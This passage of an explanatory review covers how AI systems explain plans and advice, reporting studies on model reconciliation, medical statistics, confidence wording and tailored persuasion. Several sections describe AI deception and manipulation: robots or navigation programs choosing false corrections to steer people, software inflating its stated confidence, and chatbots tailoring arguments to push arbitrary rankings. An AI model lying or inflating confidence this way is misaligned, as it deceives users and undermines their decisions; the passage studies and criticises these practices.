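The corrections are true according to the program's own model only because its designers restrict the search to changes that bring the person's model closer to that model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati remove this restriction. In their example, a robot takes a roundabout route to a swimming pool because rubble blocks the shorter ones. An honest explanation has to mention rubble in two places, but the robot could satisfy its commander just as well with a single false statement, that there is no door between the engine room and the pool.

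They then drop the requirement that the plan be a good one. If the navigation company earned money from shops on the harbour road, its program could search for the corrections that make that road look best. Two would be enough: telling the driver that the bridge is closed, which is true, and that the tunnel is closed, which is false. She could reason perfectly from this and still lose seven minutes.

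In both the honest search and the dishonest one, the user model predicts which changes to the driver's beliefs will make her agree. So a designer can't prevent lying by making these predictions more or less accurate, short of making them useless. A more promising safeguard is to check each correction against the program's own map, which requires no knowledge of the driver. This would catch the lie about the tunnel, but not a misleading choice of true facts or an error in the map.

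Finding a lie takes more computation than finding an honest explanation, because there are many more false corrections than true ones. An honest search covers at most 2^n possibilities, where n is the number of differences between the two models. For lies, Chakraborti and Kambhampati put the exponent at the combined size of the two models. The larger search gives little protection against lying, since a program has to find only one lie that works. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that language models could help invent plausible lies.

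Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people online about false explanations given within a search-and-rescue team. Participants leaned towards accepting a false explanation that saved time, most clearly when the listener was a robot (about 60% in favour). Once they learned that the listener would find out, they remained in favour only of lies told to robots. The paper compares these lies to doctors hiding bad news to avoid demoralising a patient, which both doctors and patients now support much less than they once did.

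### Letting the person ask

The driver can reveal the gap herself by asking, "Why not the bridge?" This is a contrastive question, which asks why a plan does A rather than B. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that answers such questions without first estimating what the user believes. The system turns the question into a constraint, solves the problem again with that constraint, and shows the new plan beside the old one. If she asks about the harbour road, she sees that it takes 25 minutes and the original route takes 18. If she asks about the bridge, the system finds no route that satisfies the constraint because of the closure.

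People seem to ask contrastive questions naturally. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions from them. About 90% were contrastive questions about a particular decision in the plan. In the most common kind, with 75 examples, people asked why the plan included a particular action at all.

A contrastive question can also reveal what somebody values. The driver may know that the bridge is closed and ask about the harbour road because she wants to stop at a pharmacy there. Krarup and colleagues allow that the user may still prefer her own plan after the exchange. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a later version of RADAR in which the user lists some actions that the plan should include. If the plan can't include them all, the program explains why and looks for one that keeps as many as possible. Neither system has to guess the user's preferences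 in advance.

But people ask "why not B?" mostly when a plan surprises them. A patient who wrongly expects surgery to leave a long scar is unlikely to ask "why not surgery?" if her doctor recommends tablets, because the advice fits her mistaken belief. Minimal model reconciliation would miss the mistake too, because tablets already look best to her and the shortest complete explanation is therefore to say nothing. This is a serious gap for a preference-sensitive decision, since she might have chosen surgery if she had known it needs only small cuts. A leaflet that tells every patient about the small cuts would do better than either method.

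### Teaching an unknown learner

Interaction has a provable advantage in the mathematical theory of teaching, where a teacher chooses examples and a learner adopts a rule that fits them. Suppose that on a street of 100 houses, numbers 1 to 60 belong to one clinic and the rest to another. If the teacher knows that the learner expects a single dividing line, with the low numbers on the first clinic's side, houses 60 and 61 are enough as examples. A learner who thinks any pattern is possible needs to see all 100 houses.

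In 2019 Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues studied a teacher who doesn't know which rules the learner is considering. They proved that without feedback, this teacher can do no better than to choose examples at random. That works poorly in the street example, because even 50 random houses include both 60 and 61 only about a quarter of the time. With feedback, the teacher can give a few examples, have the learner guess the rest, add examples where the guesses are wrong, and repeat. This gets provably close to the smallest set of examples that would work.

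The teacher in this procedure responds to the learner's mistakes without finding out how the learner thinks. A navigation program could similarly ask the driver which route she would take now, and explain further only if she names a bad one. But real people are less patient than the theory's learner, and each round of questions takes attention that a short explanation was meant to save.

### Reconciliation by language model

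The original method needs both models in a formal language, and few people could write their own model that way. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on human-robot teams, uses a language model for the conversation and keeps the robot's own model in formal notation. The conversation begins when the person interrupts or does something the robot's model did not predict, and it can end with a correction to either model.

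*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict, from the person's question and the robot's data, where the person's understanding differs from the robot's. For instance, the person may not realise that the robot has no record of the object they asked for. The method uses no formal model of the person, on the grounds that people would find it cumbersome to supply one.

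This removes the stored user model, but predicting a difference still means guessing what the person believes. Because the guess starts from the person's own question, it has better evidence than one made before the conversation. But it is harder to check. A driver could read through a stored list of her supposed beliefs and strike out the wrong ones, whereas here she sees only the explanation that the language model based on its guess.

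## Predicting how people will misread a report

Designers can prevent many common misreadings of a report without guessing what a particular reader believes. Medical statistics provide the best-measured examples.

### Counts instead of percentages

Suppose 1% of the women who attend routine breast screening have cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

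$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.01\times 0.80}{0.01\times 0.80+0.99\times 0.096}\approx 0.078$$

Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for cancer has it. The correct figure is easier to find from counts, as in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They simplify the problem because the 80 and the 950 already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader needs no other numbers.

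*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons of percentages and counts from 30 papers. On average, counts raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Drawing the counts as a tree can help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% of answers were correct with percentages in text, 42% with counts in text and 60% with a tree of counts. The tree also cut the median time per problem from over four and a half minutes to under three.

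Even so, three quarters of people in the average study get the answer wrong with counts. Weber and colleagues found that many people had converted the counts back into percentages, probably because they had learned to do such problems that way at school. A clinic can avoid this by doing the calculation itself and printing "Of every 100 women with a positive result, about 8 have cancer."

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide for people who design medical leaflets, describes other predictable misreadings. If a doctor says an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of sexual problems, some patients think they will have trouble in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, when the doctor means that 30–50% of patients will have problems. "30% lower risk" sounds more impressive than "5 percentage points lower", even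 when both describe the same treatment. People find "1 in 50" and "1 in 100" harder to compare than "2 in 100" and "1 in 100". A designer can choose the better wording in each case without knowing who will read it.

Experts can make mistakes with percentages too. The guide presents a bowel cancer example in both counts and percentages. In the counts version, 30 people in 10,000 have the disease, which is 0.3%, but the percentage version gives .003%.

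### Trials of decision aids

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that apply this kind of knowledge to whole decisions. They set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) covers 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 people and 71 decisions. It is the latest review of the subject for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence.

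| Outcome | Effect compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

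The third row comes closest to measuring decision quality. If 40% of patients chose in line with their values under usual care, an increase of that size would bring the figure to 70%. But only about a tenth of the trials measured this outcome, which is why Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, expresses only moderate confidence in the result. The result for regret is a little surprising, since we might expect people who choose better to regret less, although regret may depend more on how the treatment turns out.

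Usual care could mean a general leaflet or nothing. The review therefore shows that a well-designed aid works better than ordinary information or none, but not whether tailoring it to each patient would help more. As with the surgery table, the patient supplies her own values. An aid also takes little of the doctor's time, since consultations in which the doctor and patient used one together lasted 1.5 minutes longer on average.

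### Good answers that people could not use

Unlike the text of a leaflet, a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, so the user can make a mistake before there is anything to misread. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this matters in a trial published in 2025 as *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*.

The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine.

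Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but didn't include it in their final answer.

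All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. But more medical knowledge would not have closed most of this gap, because the models already recognised the conditions when they had all the facts. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts or making the important suggestion stand out, but only a new trial with real users could establish this. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. A designer who tests a report only on simulated readers may therefore miss mistakes that real readers would make.

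One remedy is for the system to ask questions before it answers. Earlier studies had found that people welcomed such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns, and Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) then built a chatbot that asks them, described in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. In a randomised comparison, participants rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. The decision to ask is based on general knowledge about users, who often don't know which details matter. Each user's answers then tell the system about that person, mainly about her situation.

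Readers' ratings of a report are weak evidence that it helps them decide better. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody could interpret test results given as percentages, while almost 30% could interpret them as counts. Yet people rated the two versions about equally useful. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate medical answers from three chatbots. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, but the laypeople liked all three about equally. The second study's sample is tiny, but both results suggest that designers should test what readers understand, because readers often can't tell when they have misunderstood.

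### How sure the adviser sounds

Readers also have to judge how far to trust an answer. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers can be a fair guide to whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured what users lose by not seeing those probabilities. Across their main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

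People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, and the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60.

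Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", yet people told right answers from wrong ones about as well with those as with the long explanations.

People did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore worked out what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal probability p:

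$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

The researchers had shown each question with different wordings to different people, so they could simulate the rule by keeping only the responses in which the wording matched it. In those responses, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rule's two cut-offs, θ₁ and θ₂, come from data on readers in general, and the rule needs no information about the person reading.

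On the multiple-choice questions, however, the rule didn't improve people's own answers. Most participants knew little about the subjects. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an adviser is unsure helps only if the reader can consult another source. A patient could ask another doctor, but the participants had to answer on the spot.

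Experts know more, but they can also misjudge when to trust an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with help from a language model. The researchers had not told them that the model's answer, or the passages it cited, would sometimes be wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when it was wrong.

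### Reporting a false level of confidence

The wording rule in the last example brings readers' beliefs closer to the truth. But designers who know how people respond to a stated confidence could also report a false one that leads to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*.

In the experiments, people answered a two-choice question, such as which city a photograph showed, by placing a marker on a scale from one answer to the other. They then saw the advice as a second marker and could move their own. The "AI" advice was the average response of an earlier group of people, and it was right on about 80% of questions. In the first round of data, participants changed their response only about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were.

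The researchers trained a small neural network on these data to predict whether a person would respond to the advice, and another to predict how far they would move. They then searched for the adjustment that would lead to the best final answers. If A is the adviser's true confidence expressed as log-odds, the adjusted confidence is

$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

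Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. Raising β makes even low-confidence advice look firm. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a true confidence of 60% appears as 80%. The adjustment never changes which answer the adviser recommends, and everyone sees the same adjusted figure.

A simpler rule from the paper's appendix shows why exaggeration can help. Suppose a doctor deciding whether a mole is suspicious follows her software's advice only if its stated confidence is more than 10 percentage points above her own. On moles like this one, she is 65% sure and right 65% of the time, while the software is 72% sure and right 72% of the time. If the software reports 72%, she keeps her own answer and gets 65 out of 100 right, but if it reports 76%, she follows its advice and gets 72 right.

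She gets those seven extra correct answers, but she is 76% confident when she should be 72% confident. One way to weigh the gain against the overconfidence is to penalise her by −ln q, where q is the probability she assigned to the correct answer. Her average penalty falls from 0.647 to 0.597. It would be 0.593 if she had followed the advice at its true confidence, so the exaggeration does little harm here. But if she is 50% sure and the software's true confidence is 52%, it would have to report over 60% to persuade her. If it reports 61%, her average penalty rises from 0.693 to 0.709, because she becomes 61% confident in an answer that has a 52% chance of being right.

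The adjustment also worked with real people. Vodrahalli and colleagues randomly assigned participants in the United States to see true or adjusted confidence, and final accuracy was higher with adjusted confidence on nearly all of the four tasks. They then tested the same adjustment in Britain on two of the tasks, with 50 new participants for each. Adjusted confidence improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points more than true confidence did when people estimated the dates of paintings, and by 1.7 points more when they identified cities.

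The obvious objection is that giving the doctor a false figure is lying to her. We wouldn't accept a human colleague who was 72% sure telling the doctor 76% because she tends to undervalue advice. It is also manipulation as defined here, because it exploits a weakness in her reasoning, and she could not endorse the false figure as a reason if she knew how the software produced it. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users, and write that they don't propose it for practical use.

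They also partly defend the adjustment as a nudge to help people absorb what a probability means, since "humans are not great at intuitive probability". A defender could add that the true figure also misleads the doctor if she takes 72% to mean that the advice isn't worth following. But the software could correct that impression honestly by showing her that, on moles like this one, it is right 72 times in 100 and doctors are right 65 times. That would give her a reason she can check. It might not be enough, since participants in the experiments knew that the advice was about 80% accurate and still often ignored it. However, they got no feedback on their own accuracy, so they couldn't compare it with the advice's.

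The benefit may also disappear once readers learn of the adjustment. If the doctor knows that 76% means 72%, she will subtract the four points, see that the advice is only seven points above her own confidence, and ignore it again. The software could raise its figure to 80%, but she could learn to correct for that too. Under Blackwell's theorem, if different true figures always get different reported figures, the reported figures are exactly as useful as the true ones to a perfect reader who knows the adjustment.

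Partial knowledge could do more damage. Suppose the doctor hears that some medical software exaggerates its confidence, so she subtracts 10 points from every figure it reports. An honest program that is 80% sure then looks 70% sure to her, so she keeps her own answer and gets 65 cases right out of 100, instead of the 80 she would have got by following the program. The experiments could not reveal such effects, because each participant answered 32 questions without finding out which answers were right. The researchers say they did not study how people adapt over time.

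### What a population model cannot fix

A single adjustment can't correct readers who err in opposite directions. Suppose a second doctor weighs advice fairly, following the software only when it reports more confidence than she has in her own answer. She is 74% sure and right 74% of the time. If the software reports its true 72%, she keeps her own answer, but if it reports 76%, she switches and gets two fewer cases right out of 100. The first doctor gets seven more right, so the exaggeration raises average accuracy only if more than 22% of doctors are like the first, and it still makes the others less accurate.

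The typical error can also reverse between settings. Participants in Vodrahalli's experiments gave their own answers first and then relied too little on the advice, while those in Steyvers's experiments saw the model's answer first and overestimated its accuracy. A designer who learned from Vodrahalli's participants to exaggerate the model's confidence would make readers like Steyvers's overestimate its accuracy even more. Designers therefore have to test a report on the kind of people who will read it, in the situation where they will use it.

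Skill with numbers also varies a great deal. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that accuracy with counts is typically 20% to 50%, depending on the task, and is higher among people who are better with numbers. Training can narrow the differences. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, one hour of training raised students' success with percentages from 36% to 64%, close to the 68% they had achieved with counts before it. But a leaflet has to work for people who have had no such training. The surgery table discussed earlier stopped being worth printing once about 31% of patients chose wrongly. Reading such a table is easier than working out a probability from a test result, but a clinic can't assume that its patients' error rate will stay below that level.

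Rare false beliefs are even harder to address. Many patients expect a long scar, so a leaflet can tell everyone that surgeons now work through small cuts. It is unlikely to help a violin teacher who thinks the anaesthetic will make her hands shake for months. Suppose there are 50 such beliefs, each held by one patient in a hundred independently of the others. About 40% of patients then hold at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a leaflet that left them all out would fail those patients. But each correction would be useful to only 1% of readers, and a leaflet that included all 50 would be too long for most people to read.

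## Whether people follow tailored advice more often

A leaflet has no room for 50 corrections that each help one reader in a hundred, but a message written for one patient could contain only the corrections she needs. This might help her understand her options better. Researchers have tested whether tailored messages also make patients more likely to follow the advice, and they disagree.

### Tailored health messages

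Since at least the 1990s, researchers have used computers to tailor messages about exercise, diet, smoking and cancer screening. A person typically fills in a questionnaire, and a program uses her answers to choose or adapt what she reads. Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, pooled 18 randomised trials of messages that encouraged exercise among people who had long-term illnesses or were at risk of them. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average activity divided by the standard deviation s:

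$$g\approx\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{tailored}}-\bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Tailored messages had an effect size (g) of 0.29 compared with no message and 0.16 compared with general health information. If activity follows a bell curve, the average person who received tailored messages was more active than about 61% of people who received nothing and about 56% of people who received general information. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

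Both tailored and general messages can remind people to exercise, so only a comparison with a good general message isolates what the information about the person adds. Latimer, Brawley and Bassett's *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* (2010), an earlier review of trials with healthy adults, found a starker difference between control groups. All 12 of its tailoring studies fitted the message to how ready the person was to start exercising, so somebody who had never considered it read something different from somebody who planned to begin that month. Tailoring had a statistically significant effect in all six studies that compared it with no message or with one on another subject, but in only one of the six that compared it with a general message about exercise. Counting significant results is crude, since a small trial can miss a real effect,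 but the pattern agrees with the later pooled figures.

Tailoring has similarly modest effects on other behaviour. *How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions* (Hodgins, Gnich and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis in which people given tailored dietary advice ate about a third of a serving more fruit and vegetables a day than people given generic advice. A 2010 meta-analysis by Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi covered 88 studies. According to *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, 56% of women given tailored messages had regular mammograms, against 50% in the comparison groups, or about one extra woman in every 17.

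Some trials find no detectable effect from tailored advice. Gibson, Tamrat and Mehl (2018), in *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation*, describe a Zambian trial of text messages encouraging men to have a medical circumcision, which lowers their risk of catching HIV. One group received messages tailored to how strongly each man already intended to have the operation, and another received general messages. Neither group differed detectably from the control group.

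The effect of tailoring also seems to depend on which facts about the person it uses. Trevena and colleagues report that people knew more after reading information tailored to their own risk factors than after reading generic information. But they found little evidence that tailoring by risk factors alone made people more likely to attend cancer screening. Tailoring by behavioural factors, such as readiness to act, seemed to work better. So an adviser may need only the facts of a patient's situation to inform her, but knowing her state of mind may help more in getting her to act.

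Even then, tailoring has no more effect than many other choices a writer makes. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10, or a g of about 0.2. Effects also varied so much across studies that a writer could not count on the option that works better on average to work better in the next study.

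A cheaper alternative to individual tailoring is to write for a group, such as women over 60 who have never had a mammogram. This uses a population model and requires no information about any one reader except that she belongs to the group. *Efficacy of tailored-print interventions to promote physical activity* notes that such material might work just as well as individual tailoring, but that the trials it reviewed could not show whether it does, because most of them compared tailored material with generic information or none.

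### Arguments fitted to a person's life

Language models can tailor a whole conversation, which the older programs could not. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets people connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT. The announcement showed two answers to the same request about saving money. Both recommended spending less and automating savings, but one used the person's salary and location to present this advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested whether this kind of tailoring changes what people decide when the recommendation stays the same.

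The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data and arguments for and against buying its shares. Participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again.

The AI argued throughout for its own ranking, which the researchers had chosen by rotating through all six possible orders, so the ranking did not depend on the participant. None of the six was the right answer. The AI used the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments with everyone.

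The researchers varied two kinds of tailoring independently. The AI matched its manner to the personality of half the participants, for instance by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. It also knew facts about half the participants, chosen independently of the first half, such as their age, occupation, income, household and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one of these facts. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that they would prefer to own something that lasts.

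When the AI used facts about participants' lives, 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. To see whether they moved towards the AI's ranking, the researchers added up how many places apart each company stood in the two rankings:

$$F(x,y)=\sum_{s\in\{A,B,C\}}\bigl|\text{pos}_x(s)-\text{pos}_y(s)\bigr|$$

If a participant ranks the companies B, A, C and the AI ranks them A, B, C, the rankings of A and B each differ by one place, so the distance F is 2. The largest possible distance is 4. Participants began at an average distance of 2.65. The conversation reduced it by 0.98 (about 37%) without facts about the participants' lives and by 1.48 (about 56%) with those facts.

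Matching the participant's personality had no reliable effect. With matching, 53.3% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Matching also brought people no closer to the AI's ranking.

Participants noticed that the AI was using facts about them and reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate it as more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy. A company that monitors only ratings would therefore miss the effect on users' decisions.

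The rotation also shows that a personal argument may be poor evidence of what suits a person. Two participants might both be teachers in their fifties who valued security. The AI could tell one that this favoured Company A and the other that it favoured Company C, depending only on which company's turn it was. Both arguments would use true facts about the companies and the participant, but neither participant would know that the AI would have used the same facts to argue for a different company.

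One result counts against tailoring having a large effect. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. After the conversation, the gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices had moved in the AI's favour by about 27 points on average, whether or not the AI had mentioned their lives. A very small change of mind can reverse the order of two companies that were nearly level, so tailoring may have changed rankings without much changing how willing people were to invest.

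### Two trials with different results

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang also held the arguments fixed, but got a different result. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city planning to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 then gave them prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and the participants answered both questions again.

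For half the participants, the assistant explained its points with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, such as cooking for a chef. In a separate, independent split, half got a warm version that praised their questions and added emojis. The study used a fictional project so that no participant would already have an opinion about it.

The plain assistant, which was neither tailored nor warm, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale, and so did warmth alone. An assistant that was both tailored and warm was about as persuasive as the plain one.

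Between 54% and 60% of the participants in every group who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. The assistant clearly influenced people, but tailoring did not detectably add to its influence.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words were not about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and ease of reading, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. This doesn't prove that length was responsible, because tailoring changed both length and content. The 7-point effects may also be partly luck, since the trial was only large enough to reliably detect effects about a third bigger.

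Participants in those two trials did not talk about a problem of their own. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In the control group, the chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next. In the survey group, it had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values. In the memory group, it had summaries of the earlier conversations.

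After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today." On the first day, agreement was 0.39 points lower in the survey group and 0.34 points lower in the memory group than in the control group.

The difference may come from the chatbots' instructions on how to personalise, rather than from a dislike of advice from a machine that knows about the person it is advising. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before they have built up any rapport. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. It did have the same personalisation instructions as the survey group's chatbot, as the researchers note in a footnote.

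Those instructions described the chatbot as a personalised assistant with access to the user's personal context, and called for very few generic responses. In the memory group, the chatbot had the instructions but not the context. The drop in that group was nearly as large as in the survey group, so the instructions may account for most of the drop in both. If so, the first day's results are weak evidence of how people respond to an adviser that knows them.

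The later sessions are more informative about that, because from the second day the memory group's chatbot had earlier sessions to draw on. The gap did not widen, and willingness to act on the advice rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey group. On the fitted trend, the survey group's gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

A final task measured behaviour instead of intentions. Participants listed uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from an AI, some of which were physically impossible. Neither tailored group accepted more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones, even though its members had said they were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice. This result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple tests.

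### What might reconcile the results

| | Rahman and colleagues | Yazan and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ranking three stocks | Approving a fictional city's budget | The participant's own relationships |
| Personal information used | Circumstances and values | Job or studies, and hobbies | Survey answers or past conversations |
| What the untailored AI knew beforehand | The person's ranking and reasons | Nothing about the person | Nothing about the person |
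| What tailoring could change | Framing and emphasis | Analogies and terminology | The advice itself and its wording |
| Measure of uptake | Change in ranking | Change in decision | Stated willingness to act |
| Effect of tailoring | Higher uptake | No detectable difference | Lower at first, then a narrowing gap |

The most plausible explanation is that personal details help when they are relevant to the choice. Income and age are ordinary reasons to prefer one investment to another, so an argument that mentions them sounds relevant. Being a chef has no bearing on how much a city should set aside for a flood barrier. Yazan and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment that is consistent with this. When an AI's explanations matched the criteria people used to decide, they agreed with its advice more often in two of three tasks.

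The results also depend on what the researchers measured. If Rahman's team had asked only how likely people were to invest, they would have reported that tailoring had no effect. If Yazan's team had asked only about confidence in the experts, they would have reported that tailoring backfires. Akbulut's team measured stated willingness, which may be a poor guide to either outcome, because people can be wrong about what they will do or may want to seem independent.

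The three control groups also received different things. In the stock trial, even the "untailored" AI had each person's ranking of the companies and the reasons for it, and it responded to those reasons. It lacked only the facts about the person's life. The trial therefore measured the value of adding those facts when the adviser already had a good deal of information about what the person thought. It can't show how an adviser with no user model would have done.

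Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. The stock trial's best estimate is that facts about people's lives doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking, but the data are compatible with anything from a 23% increase to more than a tripling. An effect near the bottom of that range would be consistent with the small gains from tailored health messages, and with large political persuasion experiments in which tailoring added little.

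None of the three trials tested model reconciliation, the kind of tailoring with the strongest theoretical case. Telling a driver that the bridge is closed should change her route far more often than an analogy from her job would. A trial of model reconciliation would need a task in which people hold different false beliefs. It would compare correcting each person's own mistake with giving everyone the same full list of corrections.

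### How far people follow advice that nobody tailored

Tailoring has less to add when people already follow general advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how their choices performed. Each then saw one of two fixed lists of recommended percentages, either an aggressive one from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both models worked from the same table of products and had no information about the participants, who learned only that an AI had made the recommendation.

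After seeing the list, 81% revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. The researchers measured the overall influence of the advice by placing every portfolio on a line with the cautious list at 0 and the aggressive list at 1. People who saw the aggressive list ended up 0.37 further along the line than people who saw the cautious one, so about 37% of the difference between the lists carried over into their choices.

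Half the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the logic of the recommended portfolio. The explanation made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a study in which nurses and shift planners tried a program that suggested changes to a rota. They generally liked having an explanation for each suggestion, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they accepted the suggestions or how confident they were in their decisions.

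Human advisers may tailor their advice less than clients assume. In 2017 Foerster and colleagues studied how far the portfolios of Canadian financial advisers' clients reflected the clients and how far they reflected the advisers. Choi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that human advisers do little to fit portfolios to their clients. Meeting an adviser in person and answering questions about one's finances can make advice feel individual even when the recommendation is not.

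An adviser can tailor the recommendation itself or only the argument for it. In the surgery example, an adviser that knew how much a patient minded the risk of harm could recommend a better treatment for her. The AI in the stock trial used people's values only to argue for a ranking it already had. Tailoring only the argument can make people more likely to follow a recommendation, but it doesn't improve the recommendation.

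### When following advice improves a decision

The pension experiment shows how far the two can come apart. How much risk to take with a pension is a preference-sensitive decision. It depends on a person's age, other savings and tolerance for losses. Yet participants took on more or less risk according to which list the researchers had randomly assigned to them. Choi and colleagues also compared the portfolios' Sharpe ratios, a standard measure of how much return an investor gets for the risk taken:

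$$\text{Sharpe ratio}=\frac{\text{expected return}-\text{return on a safe investment}}{\text{volatility}}$$

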